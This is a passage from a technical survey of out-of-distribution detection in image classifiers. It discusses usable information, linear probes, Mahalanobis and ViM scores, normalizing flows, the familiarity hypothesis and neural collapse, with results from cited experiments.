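Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the reader. Choose a family V of prediction rules, such as all linear classifiers. For a property s of the input, such as its colour, the usable information in the features h is

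I_V(h → s) = H_V(s) − H_V(s|h)

H_V(s) is the lowest average log loss a rule in V can reach without using the features, and H_V(s|h) is the lowest with them. If V contains every possible rule, the difference is the ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, the difference is proportional to R², the share of the variance that a linear regression explains.

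Suppose two features are each −1 or 1 at random, and a picture is red when they agree and blue when they differ. The features determine the colour, so they hold one bit of information about it. A linear classifier cannot do better than guessing, because each feature's two values are equally common among red and blue pictures, but a small neural network can recover the colour perfectly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise separates total from usable information, since a representation can hold a lot of information about a property but little that a given model can use.

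Computation can create usable information, but it cannot increase the total amount of information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything the plain text does but is useless to an ordinary reader until somebody decrypts it. The rule that further processing cannot add mutual information still limits every detector, but we can infer little from it about how hard the remaining information is to find.

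A probe for colour is trained on examples with colour labels, while a detector is usually fitted only to known images and has to flag an unusual colour without having learned that colour matters. A probe's success therefore proves that the features contain the information, but not that a score fitted to known data will respond to it.

### What linear probes find before and after training

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. They trained a network to name one of these properties. The other two varied independently of it, so they were irrelevant to the task. Training used seven of the ten values of each property, so guessing would give an accuracy of 14.3%.

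They trained ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an early convolutional network, then froze the weights and fitted a linear probe for each property to the activations of the upper layers. They fitted the same probes to networks with random weights as a baseline for what training had added or removed.

The networks already carried a lot of information before training. A probe could read colour perfectly from untrained ResNet-50 and from the last convolutional layer of untrained AlexNet, while shape was harder to read and texture harder still. Each image in a second set showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. A probe on the same layer of untrained AlexNet identified each of the two letters more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

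Training made probes for the relevant property more accurate wherever they had room to improve. Probes for the irrelevant properties were less accurate than on the untrained network but still above chance. In AlexNet, the probes for irrelevant properties were most accurate on the last convolutional layer and became less accurate with each layer after it.

The decline in probe accuracy probably involves more than a change of scale, because a linear probe with no limit on its weights can undo uniform shrinkage. For example, it could multiply h₂ = 0.0067·x₂ by 149 to recover x₂. The lower accuracy suggests that the property became mixed with other variation, became harder to read linearly, or partly disappeared, but we can't determine which from the probes.

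Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on data in which two properties always occurred together and predicted the label equally well. The networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. In each pair, they favoured the property that a probe could read more easily before training. In AlexNet, the less favoured property sometimes became harder to read than in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

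In a further experiment with binary inputs, one property was linearly readable, while a harder one required a nonlinear combination and predicted the label 90% of the time. The networks sometimes suppressed the harder property in favour of the easier one, even when the easier one predicted the label less well.

The network that recognizes a truck by its wheels alone is the same kind of case. If every known red object is a triangle, a network can classify by colour and keep less of the shape information needed to recognize a red square as new.

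These experiments used artificial pictures and small training sets, and Hermann and Lampinen narrowed AlexNet's penultimate layer to 29 units for the shape, texture and colour task. That leaves less room for irrelevant properties than the 2,048 features of an ordinary ResNet-50. But ResNet-50 also partially suppressed these properties, so the narrow layer can't be the whole explanation.

### What can be reconstructed from late layers

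Feature inversion is the attempt to rebuild an image from its features. In 2016, Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox trained a second network to do this. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) summarizes this line of research as showing that early layers preserve photographic detail, while later layers keep content that depends less on the image's exact appearance.

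A recognizable reconstruction can be misleading, because the inverting network learns what natural images look like and can fill in details that the features do not contain. If its training images often showed trucks on roads, it could draw a road under a truck photographed on grass.

Spiridonov and colleagues tested one layer at a time instead. A convolutional layer reads small patches of the previous layer's output, and they measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct a patch from the layer's response to it. They scored the reconstruction with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average patch. They used 40,000 training patches and 8,000 validation patches per layer in nine networks trained on ImageNet.

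In seven of the nine networks, R² fell from about 1 in the first layer that reads more than one position to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. Random weights in the same layers gave similar values, so the fall does not show that training discards more of the input with depth. Averaged over layers, the difference in R² between trained and random weights ranged from −0.103 for AlexNet to 0.039 for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and was only −0.003 for ResNet-50. The shape of the layer accounts for much of the loss. Some ResNet-50 layers, for example, reduce a patch of 1,152 numbers to 128.

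Layers trained specifically for reconstruction did better than both in nearly every case, so the same number of outputs could preserve more information than a classifier's layers do.

The random layer received patches from the trained network, so the comparison shows what one layer loses but not what training had already changed in earlier layers. This may explain a surprising result on CIFAR-10, where R² rose again in the late layers and reached 0.93 in the last layer of ResNet-18, compared with 0.49 after training on CIFAR-100. Random weights gave almost the same difference, which suggests that it comes from the patches. The patches reaching that layer in the CIFAR-10 network may already have contained less variation.

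The decoder's R² also gives more weight to directions in which the input varies a lot. A layer could therefore score well while losing faint signals, or badly while preserving them. Detection can depend on those faint signals, so a reconstruction score is a poor guide to it.

### The faint directions that reveal house numbers

The experiment by Kamoi and Kobayashi, who sorted the 512 feature directions of a CIFAR-10 network by variance, tests faint signals directly. It relies on rewriting the squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum over those directions:

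M = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y₅₁₂²/λ₅₁₂

Here yᵢ is the deviation along direction i, and λᵢ is the variance of the training data along it. Because the terms are added together, one can keep some directions and drop the rest. Kamoi and Kobayashi split the sum after the ninth term, a cut-off they call arbitrary. The first nine directions accounted for about 70% of the variance.

With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as unknown inputs, directions 10 to 512 gave an AUROC of 0.941, slightly above the 0.939 from the full distance. The first nine directions alone gave 0.881. The Euclidean distance from the mean, which the high-variance directions dominate, gave 0.893.

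The AUROCs of 0.941 and 0.881 use slightly different directions from the classification accuracies of 94.1% for the first nine directions and 20.5% for the rest. For the accuracies, Kamoi and Kobayashi left the differences between class averages in the data, so the leading directions could capture what separates the classes. For these AUROCs, they first subtracted the class averages, so the leading directions describe variation within classes. The 20.5% accuracy has a matching AUROC of 0.939, but the 94.1% accuracy has none, so the comparison for the leading nine is only approximate.

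An accuracy of 20.5% is also about twice chance for ten classes, so the faint directions contain some class information. Their information about house numbers is suppressed because the known data vary little along them, and much of it probably doesn't affect scores based on class probabilities.

If the two kinds of score use different information, combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi combined a Mahalanobis distance that ignores the classes with ODIN, a detector based on softmax outputs. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers was 0.974 with the distance alone, 0.938 with ODIN alone, and 0.990 with both. But the distance used all layers of the network, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from the penultimate layer.

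### Scores that read what the head ignores

The simplest way to use this information is to measure how large a part of the feature vector lies in the null space of the head. With a null-space score, an input counts as unusual when this part is larger than it normally is for known images.

*ViM* (2022), short for virtual-logit matching, chooses the directions from the training features instead of the head's weights. It finds the D directions along which these features vary most and treats everything outside them as the residual r(x). According to *In or Out?* (2023), D is usually 1,000 for networks with at least 2,048 features and half the number of features for networks with fewer than 768. A ResNet-18 with 512 features therefore has a 256-dimensional residual.

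ViM turns the length of the residual into the logit of an imaginary extra class, α‖r(x)‖. The constant α is the average largest logit of known images divided by their average residual length, which puts the new logit on the same scale as the others. The score is the softmax probability of the extra class. As Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier show, it ranks inputs in the same order as

α‖r(x)‖ + E(x)

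where E(x) is the energy. Take the truck picture, with an energy of −5.07, and suppose that known images have an average largest logit of 6 and an average residual length of 2, so that α is 3. If the truck's residual has length 2, its score is 0.93. An unknown object with the same three logits but a residual of length 3 scores 3.93. The energy alone could not have separated them.

The residual's length still depends on the original scale of the features, so a direction that varies very little can be masked by one that varies more. Whitened discriminant analysis deals with this by first rescaling the features so that the variation within classes is equal in every direction. It then separates the directions that distinguish the class averages (at most nine for ten classes) from the rest, and a detector can measure distance in both parts. Rescaling also amplifies noise, and directions with very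 little variance are hard to estimate from limited data.

### When the residue does not help

An unknown image may have a residual typical of known images. *ViM* reports smaller gains on collections of such images and gives iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, as an example. A new plant may differ from known ones along directions in which known images already vary, and the residual excludes these directions by design. The energy term may still help detect the plant, but then the ViM score has little advantage over energy alone.

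An image from a known class can also have a large residual. A new camera or compression method may shift its features in directions that the head ignores. Rejecting that image is an error under the narrow definition of an unknown input.

*ViM* also notes that a method without training is limited by the quality of the original features. Even a difference that remains in those features may be useless if known images vary just as much in the same direction.

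The success with house numbers may not carry over to harder cases. The Mahalanobis distance also uses directions in which the features vary little, but in tests by Sun and colleagues it missed most scene photographs when the network was trained on CIFAR-10, and it performed close to chance on ImageNet. These failures may mean that the network removed the relevant differences, or that the formula fits the features poorly.

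### How accurate is "discard"?

Classifiers usually suppress broad properties of an image rather than discard them. Colour, shape and texture could still be partly read from the features after training on tasks that did not need them, and the faint directions of a CIFAR-10 classifier responded strongly to images of house numbers. A detector that uses only the logits may also miss some information still in the features.

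Some operations in a classifier do remove information. ReLU gives −1 and −3 the same output, and averaging a grid of values can give different spatial patterns the same result. Other neurons may preserve the difference, but if none do, no later calculation can restore it. Training affects which differences these operations remove, because it sets the weights that produce their inputs.

The evidence does not settle whether the features lose the subtle differences between a new class and a similar known one or only suppress them. A probe or detector that succeeds proves that the information is present, but a failure does not prove that it is absent, because a stronger probe or detector might succeed. Training one on labelled unknown inputs would be a stricter test than using any score fitted to known data alone.

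## What happens to unknown inputs when the features leave information out?

How much a detector loses by using only the features depends on what information they leave out and how much we know about the unknown inputs in advance.

### The best possible test

Let p_in(x) be the density of known inputs and p_out(x) the density of unknown ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, states that the best test on the input computes the ratio

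R(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

and rejects inputs for which it is high. No other test that accepts the same share of known inputs accepts fewer unknown ones.

The best test on the features uses the ratio R(h) = p_out(h) / p_in(h), where each density pools all the inputs that share the feature vector h. It cannot beat the best test on the full input x, which uses R(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x), because any test on h(x) is also a test on x. The two tests are equally good at every threshold only if inputs with the same features also have the same R(x). Features can therefore leave out a lot of information without harming detection, as long as that information does not affect the ratio. But the ratio depends on the unknown inputs, which the training set does not contain.

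Suppose a classifier separates cats from trucks, both equally common, and every unknown input is a dog. Dogs look different from both, so the best test on the image has an AUROC of 1. But suppose the features record only whether the object has fur, which cats and dogs have and trucks don't. The best test on the features then scores furry objects as more likely to be unknown. This ranks dogs above trucks but ties them with cats, for an AUROC of 0.75. To accept 95% of known inputs, the test has to accept all the trucks and 90% of the cats. It then also accepts 90% of the dogs, because their features are identical to those of cats.

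Even the AUROC of 0.75 requires knowing that the unknown inputs have fur. Half of the known inputs have fur, so a detector fitted only to them treats inputs with and without fur as equally normal and has an AUROC of 0.5.

The dogs in this example are a case of feature collapse, in which an unknown input receives features that lie among those of known inputs. Detection becomes difficult when the dogs' feature vectors are scattered over the same region as the cats', even though a dog and a cat will rarely have identical vectors. Collapse depends on the unknown input, because a network that gives dogs and cats similar features may still give boats features far from those of all its training data.

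Li and colleagues produced nearly this situation with real images. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which it did with 95% accuracy. When dogs were the unknown inputs, detecting them by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a plot of the two leading feature directions, the dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats.

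A plot of two directions cannot rule out a difference in the others, and the 0.537 does not measure everything the features contain. If dogs had exactly the same features as cats, a test designed for dogs could still reach 0.83, because two thirds of the known images show airplanes or trucks. But it would do so by rejecting every cat, so it would be useless in practice.

### A perfect density of the features

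A natural response is to model the distribution of the features as accurately as possible. A normalizing flow is a neural network f that can also run backwards. It turns a feature vector into another vector of the same length, and training adjusts it until its outputs follow a standard normal distribution q. The density of a feature vector is then

p(h) = q(f(h)) · |det ∂f/∂h|

where the second factor corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around h.

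The classifier loses information when it turns x into h. The flow is invertible, so it loses no more. The density p(h) adds up the probability of every image with features h, so a dog with the same features as a cat gets the same density as the cat. In the fur example, the exact density is 0.5 for both values of the feature, so it does not help to detect dogs.

In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) trained flows on the frozen penultimate-layer features of existing classifiers. They scaled each feature vector to length 1 before training and used no class labels or unknown images. The table gives the flows' AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. SUN and Places are collections of scene photographs.

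| Score | Textures | iNaturalist | SUN | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.816 | 0.805 |
| Energy | 0.868 | 0.906 | 0.866 | 0.840 |
| Flow density of the features | 0.982 | 0.818 | 0.786 | 0.725 |

The flow performs very well on textures, which look least like the photographs in ImageNet, but does worse than the oldest baseline on the other three collections. The features matter as much as the density model. The same method reached 0.922 on iNaturalist with features from Swin-T, a transformer more accurate than the ResNet-50, and beat the softmax baseline on every collection except Places.

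Fitting the flow more closely to the features did not help either. For a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as unknown inputs, the flow's AUROC fell from 0.961 after one pass through the training data to 0.844 after a thousand. Training raised the flow's probability for the house numbers as well as the known images. Overfitting explains part of the decline, but Cook and colleagues found that detection peaked well before the usual signs of overfitting appeared, so they stopped training after one pass for all their reported results.

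Li and colleagues found the same conflict in a simpler density model of ImageNet features, the Gaussian behind the Mahalanobis distance. When they gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix, the model fit known images worse, but detection on one near-OOD set improved at every step.

In a one-dimensional example, known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unknown inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. Under the true density of the known data, −2 and 2 are equally unusual, and ranking inputs by that density gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking larger numbers as more unusual gives 0.92, because the unknown inputs lie mostly on the positive side, which can't be learned from even a perfect density model of the known data.

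Density models can still work much better on features than on pixels. The flow that reached 0.961 on house numbers using ResNet-18 features had the same design as Glow, which did far worse than guessing on the same images when it was trained on pixels.

Leaving information out can thus help a practical detector, though not the best possible one. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captures the frequency of every breed makes ordinary dogs look very unusual. A model of the species alone would avoid this error but would miss a new breed, so the right level of detail depends on which inputs the user wants to reject.

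### A reader trained on the unknown images

Li and colleagues measured what the features contain by giving a classifier the information that a detector lacks. They used four networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and two vision transformers, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. The unknown images came from Textures, iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains images from classes in the larger ImageNet database that do not overlap with the thousand.

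For each combination, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the features of known images from those of unknown ones, and tested it on held-out images. In a second comparison, they kept the Mahalanobis distance but restricted it to the most useful directions. They ran a principal component analysis, which orders directions by variance, on the known and unknown features together, and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest AUROC.

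With A for AUROC, this splits the shortfall of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance into three parts:

1 − A_Maha = (1 − A_oracle) + (A_selected − A_Maha) + (A_oracle − A_selected)

The first part of the error comes from indistinguishable features, which even the oracle cannot separate. The second part comes from irrelevant features and disappears when the distance uses only the selected components. The rest of the error remains with this restricted distance but not with the oracle.

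Selecting the components raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. This means the features of these networks contained much of the information, but the distance did not use it.

Directions that don't help distinguish unknown inputs from known ones can make detection much worse. Suppose the known features vary independently with variance 1 in every direction, and the unknown features differ only by a shift of 5 in a single direction. A detector using only that direction would separate them almost perfectly. The squared Mahalanobis distance instead adds up the squared deviations in all directions, so random variation in the others can hide the shift. The AUROC of this distance is about 0.95 with 32 directions, 0.71 with 512 and 0.61 with 2,048.

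The selection needs examples of the unknown inputs, and it did not carry over to other unknown sets. On ViT-S/16, the best 32 components for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Scores designed to discount unhelpful directions using known data alone, such as ViM, gave the vision transformers little or no gain. No fixed rule about variance works in every case, since low-variance directions helped detect the house numbers in Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 network, while Li and colleagues got their gains by dropping such directions.

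Larger networks reduced both kinds of error, but slowly. The largest one tested, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, was pretrained on a large image collection without labels, and its oracle still had an error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD. With the maximum softmax probability, FPR@95 on ImageNet-OOD fell from 83% for ResNet-18 to 56% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2.

### Is the error irreducible?

Li and colleagues write that no feature-based method can avoid the oracle's error. But the oracle is linear, so its error is a lower bound only for linear methods. Suppose a feature is −1 for one known class, 1 for another, and 0 for every unknown input. No linear rule can achieve an AUROC above 0.5, but the distance to the nearest class average separates known from unknown inputs perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance is not linear in the features either, so the oracle's error is not strictly a lower bound even for the method whose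 error it is used to break down. A nonlinear classifier trained on the same features would be a stronger test.

The oracle can also make the features look better than they are. If a new class had exactly the same features as one of a thousand known classes, the oracle could reach an AUROC of 0.9995 by rejecting every image from both classes. The effect is weaker when the test set has many new classes, but an AUROC averaged over all known images can still hide a class that the detector always rejects. *GHOST*, which fits a separate Gaussian to the features of each class, reports that performance can vary greatly between classes.

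The error is irreducible only when unknown inputs have the same features as known ones. The oracle's error is an estimate of how often this happens, and that estimate may be too high or too low.

The gap between the oracle and ordinary detectors is better supported, because the oracle's performance shows that the features contain the information. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, reports a similar gap. In one test, a ResNet-50 was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-10 images served as the unknown inputs. A linear probe trained on both kinds of image reached an AUROC of 0.953 on the penultimate-layer features, while the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances reached 0.635.

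The phrase in the title refers to a different representation, a list of 77 numbers describing how switching off parts of a network changes its output vector. With this representation, the gap was mostly between 0.02 and 0.10 for near-OOD inputs. Balachandran withdrew an earlier claim that the gap grows as unknown inputs become more similar to known ones, because the measure of similarity had been a detection score.

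A large gap between a detector and a linear reader can also be a sign of a faulty benchmark. In the preprint, a detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326 for memos, far worse than guessing, because the supposedly unknown memos belonged to a class in the training set and the detector had correctly learned that they were normal. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. A linear reader separated the memos almost perfectly in both cases. None of the 24 standard pairs of image collections that Balachandran checked had this fault.

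### Detecting what is missing

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) offers an explanation for why detectors that use scores computed from the logits work as well as they do, even though the classifier's features leave out so much. A network trained on trucks has features that respond to wheels, cabs and windscreens. A dog activates few of them, so all its logits are low. The detector can therefore flag the dog because familiar features are missing, without any feature that responds to dogs.

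Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six classes of CIFAR-10 and counted how many features exceeded a given level for each image. With the level set at 1, images of the six known classes had about ten such features on average, and images of the other four classes had about six.

A second experiment tested whether the missing features describe the object or its background. The researchers trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and used seven others as unknowns, then blurred only the object in each known image. Features that became weaker must have been responding at least partly to the object. For each unknown image, the researchers compared each feature's contribution to the largest logit with its usual contribution on known images. In the image that the detector scored as most unusual, features sensitive to the object lowered the logit by a total of 7.5, of which 6.2 came from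 features that normally respond to a known object and raise its logit. This latter group accounted for nearly all the variation in the detector's score across the unknown images.

The hypothesis also predicts that a detector will mistake a mostly hidden known object for a new one, because its familiar features are missing too. In the same experiment, the AUROC for separating known from new objects fell from 0.67 to 0.54 when the known objects were blurred. Dietterich and Guyer also expect a detector to miss a new object when a familiar one appears beside it in a photograph, since the familiar object would keep the logit high.

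A classifier also confuses new classes with known classes that share many of their features, and does so with high confidence. Lang (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*. When there are few known classes, even crude similarity can be enough to cause it. Li and colleagues tested their example of a network whose only known classes were cars and trucks, and its confidence on dogs was nearly indistinguishable from its confidence on trucks.

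Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that the largest logit would detect new classes better than the Mahalanobis distance, because the largest logit uses only the features relevant to each class. Their CIFAR-10 results supported this prediction, with AUROCs of 0.883 for the largest logit and 0.597 for the Mahalanobis distance. Their explanation does not cover every successful detector. For example, a detector can use the low-variance directions to identify images of house numbers as unknown even if no familiar feature is missing.

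### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes also tend to be better at detecting new ones. One might expect the opposite, because training for higher accuracy could make features more specialized. Over several small benchmarks and three training methods, accuracy on known classes and AUROC on new ones had a correlation of 0.95, partly because handwritten digits are easier than photographs for both tasks. For a range of architectures trained on the same ImageNet classes, the correlation was 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

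They also improved the training of a single small network by training for more epochs and using stronger augmentation and softened labels. On TinyImageNet, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rose from 0.577, the figure in earlier work, to 0.827. Using the largest logit instead added only 0.003. They argue that much of the apparent progress of specialized detection methods could have come from better classifiers.

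Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate classifiers detect unknown inputs better because their probabilities are better calibrated, meaning that the classifiers' confidence matches how often they are right. But calibration describes known inputs and doesn't guarantee anything about a class the network has never seen. The familiarity hypothesis gives a more direct reason, which is that a better classifier has more specific features for each known class, so fewer new objects will activate them.

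High accuracy does not guarantee that a classifier can detect unknown inputs. A network that distinguished 98 models of car with 97.1% accuracy detected new models with an AUROC of 0.940 when they were dissimilar to the known ones and 0.822 when they were similar. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate but could not detect dogs, because telling a cat from a truck takes far less information than telling a cat from a dog.

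Detection depends more on whether separating the known classes requires the features that would distinguish a new class from them. To test this, Dietterich and Guyer chose ten classes of CIFAR-100 as known and ten others as new, then trained one network on the ten known classes and another on those ten plus the remaining 80. In both cases, the detector used only the logits of the ten known classes. Training on the extra classes raised its AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.588, even with features from the 90-class network.

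Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet classifiers and found that detection improved roughly in line with accuracy up to about 75%. Above that, detection varied widely among networks with similar accuracy, depending on their earlier training data. The best results on ImageNet-OOD came from networks pre-trained on the larger ImageNet database, which contains the supposedly unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues noticed the same advantage in a vision transformer that did better than its accuracy predicted. Because these networks had already been trained on the supposedly unknown classes, their scores are little evidence of how they would handle a class that is new to them.

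## Does tighter clustering of the classes help or hurt detection?

A classifier trained for long enough tends to pull the features of each class together until they almost coincide. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, called this neural collapse. It could hurt detection by erasing the differences that would reveal an unknown input, or help by leaving empty space around the known classes, and published experiments support both views.

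### Four properties of a collapsed network

Training often continues after the network classifies every training image correctly, because the loss can still fall. In a three-class network, the loss is 0.013 when the correct logit exceeds both others by 5, and 0.00009 when it exceeds them by 10. Papyan and colleagues observed four properties during this terminal phase of training. In the table, μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, μ_G is the average over all classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the features within a class, and w_c is the head's weight row for class c.

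| Property | As training continues | In words |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | Σ_W → 0 | The features of each class shrink to their average |
| NC2 | ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ becomes equal for all c, and cos(μ_c − μ_G, μ_c′ − μ_G) → −1/(C − 1) | The class averages lie equally far from the centre, at equal angles |
| NC3 | w_c/‖w_c‖ − (μ_c − μ_G)/‖μ_c − μ_G‖ → 0 | Each weight row points towards its class average |
| NC4 | argmax (w_c·h + b_c) → argmin ‖h − μ_c‖ | The network chooses the class with the nearest average |

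The arrangement in NC2 is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. For three classes, it is an equilateral triangle.

Researchers usually measure how far the clusters have tightened with

NC1 = trace(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages and † marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only where it is not zero. A lower value means tighter clusters. Σ_B is zero in every direction along which the class averages do not differ, so the measure counts spread in at most C − 1 directions. A CIFAR-10 network with 512 features could therefore have a very low NC1 and still have plenty of spread in the other 503 directions, some of which may help a detector.

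### Why training favours collapse

Cross-entropy alone does not require the features of a class to coincide, because spread in a direction that the head ignores leaves the loss unchanged. If training could place every feature vector freely, adding a small penalty on squared length would favor features that coincide. Suppose two truck pictures have features (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and the head ignores the second number. Moving both to their average, (1, 0), keeps the classification loss the same but lowers the mean squared length from 1.25 to 1.

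Cross-entropy also favours the average in the directions that the head does use. For a fixed head, it is a convex function of the features, so the loss at the average of two feature vectors is never higher than the average of their losses.

The penalty also limits how far apart the classes can move. If the classes are equally common, the best arrangement within this limit gives each class the same lead over every other, which produces the equal distances and angles of NC2. A weight row of a given length gives the largest lead when it points toward its own class average, as in NC3.

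*Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) proposed a model in which the features can move freely, and found that collapse emerges there too. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), later theory confirmed that collapse is a global minimum of the cross-entropy loss under mild conditions. A real network can't move each image's features independently, because it uses the same weights for every image. Ordinary weight decay also penalizes those weights instead of the features. Real networks therefore tend to approach collapse without reaching it.

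### What a collapsed feature vector contains

Suppose the three classes are truck, car and ship, with average features at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the spread within each class is exactly zero, every training picture of a truck has the features (1, 0), whether it shows a red pickup or a white tanker. The features then contain log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information about each training picture, all of it about the class rather than which member of the class the picture shows. The Mahalanobis distance is also undefined, because a covariance matrix of zeros has no inverse.

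*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) points out that the definitions of neural collapse apply only to training data. The features of a new truck image may lie some way from (1, 0), and those of a dog image may lie anywhere. Some inputs must have features between the classes, because when a truck photograph is gradually blended into a car photograph, the features of a continuous network pass continuously from one class average to the other. The blended pictures would be easy to detect, but the features of a real unknown image may still lie on one of the three points.

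### An experiment in which tighter clusters hurt

In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its class. The detector took 128 features from a middle stage of the network and 512 from the last, rescaled them to length 1, and computed a Mahalanobis distance. A small additional network combined this distance with the entropy of the class probabilities and a measure of how closely the features pointed towards a known class.

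CenterLoss improved classification accuracy but lowered the average AUROC for detecting unknown images from 0.948 to 0.937. The unknown images were house numbers, 50 classes of CIFAR-100, and random noise. Ray argues that overly tight clusters reduce the margins between classes and distort the covariance used to compute the Mahalanobis distance.

The difference is small. The additional network had also trained on 5,000 images of house numbers from the same collection as one of the test sets, so the average partly measures how well the detector recognizes a kind of image used in training.

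### An experiment in which tighter clusters helped

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, varied neural collapse between layers of the same network. They trained VGG17 (an older convolutional design), two ResNets and two small vision transformers on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

They inserted a projector between the usual feature extractor, or encoder, and the head. The projector had two layers with fixed weights in the symmetric arrangement of NC2, and they rescaled its output to length 1. They discouraged collapse in the encoder with a penalty that pushed the features of different images apart. They then used the energy score to detect images from eight other collections.

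VGG17's features were more tightly clustered at the projector than at the encoder (NC1 of 0.39 versus 2.18), and the average FPR@95 was lower (65% versus 88%). The other four networks showed the same pattern, with FPR@95 falling by 8 to 16 percentage points. But the projector's features were much less useful for learning new classes. Probes trained to classify the images in the eight collections got 66% wrong with VGG17's projector features, compared with 42% with its encoder features.

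On Flowers-102, the features from VGG17's projector were worse than those from its encoder for identifying flower species, but better for detecting that the flowers were unknown. The probe's error in naming species rose from 25% at the encoder to 65% at the projector, while the share of flowers that the detector accepted as known fell from 82% to 42%. A detector doesn't need the details that distinguish one flower species from another, because it only has to determine that the picture shows no known class.

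These results do not show that collapse adds information, because the projector computes its output from the encoder's features and can't add anything about the input. The energy score worked better on the projector's features, but a different score might have extracted the same information from the encoder's features.

### Does the degree of collapse predict detection?

The encoder and the projector are different layers, so collapse may not explain the whole difference between them. Harun and colleagues also trained several variants of the VGG17 network, which allow a comparison at the projector alone. The table lists the variants from tightest clusters to loosest, with the average FPR@95 of each over the eight collections.

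| Change from the main VGG17 design | NC1 at the projector | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Head fixed in the NC2 arrangement | 0.088 | 69% |
| No penalty against collapse in the encoder | 0.260 | 67% |
| Wider projector | 0.320 | 70% |
| Batch normalization instead of group normalization | 0.372 | 69% |
| One projector layer instead of two | 0.375 | 87% |
| None | 0.393 | 65% |
| Stronger penalty against collapse in the encoder | 0.428 | 66% |
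| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74% |
| No rescaling to length 1 | 0.579 | 69% |

NC1 is a poor guide to which of these networks detects best. Its rank correlation with FPR@95 is −0.12, and FPR@95 does not rise from the top of the table to the bottom, as it would if tighter clusters reliably improved detection. We can't conclude that collapse has no effect, because the variants differ in more than their degree of collapse.

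An ordinary VGG17, without the projector or the penalty, is another exception. Its classes were more tightly clustered (NC1 of 0.77) than those in the modified network's encoder, yet it accepted 95% of unknown images, compared with 88% for the encoder.

### Two kinds of feature normalization

Rescaling feature vectors to length 1 during training, unlike rescaling them afterwards, changes what the network learns. In the VGG17 experiment, rescaling the projector's output tightened the clusters there, lowering NC1 from 0.58 to 0.39, and reduced FPR@95 from 69% to 65%. However, it loosened the clusters at the encoder, where NC1 rose from 1.79 to 2.18.

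In a 2023 paper, Haas, Yolland and Rabus linked neural collapse and normalization to better detection. Later authors who describe its findings agree that normalization helped but disagree about why. Harun and colleagues write that normalization induces collapse and thereby separates known from unknown inputs. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites the same paper as evidence that collapse harms this separation and that normalization partly repairs the damage.

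Normalization after training cannot cause collapse, because the network no longer changes. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, rescale the features of a trained network before they compute the class averages and the covariance. This variant clearly beat the original Mahalanobis distance in the *MahaVar* comparison. *MahaVar* attributes the gain to rescaled features fitting the method's Gaussian assumption better. The gain is therefore not evidence for or against tightening the clusters during training.

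### Detectors built on collapse

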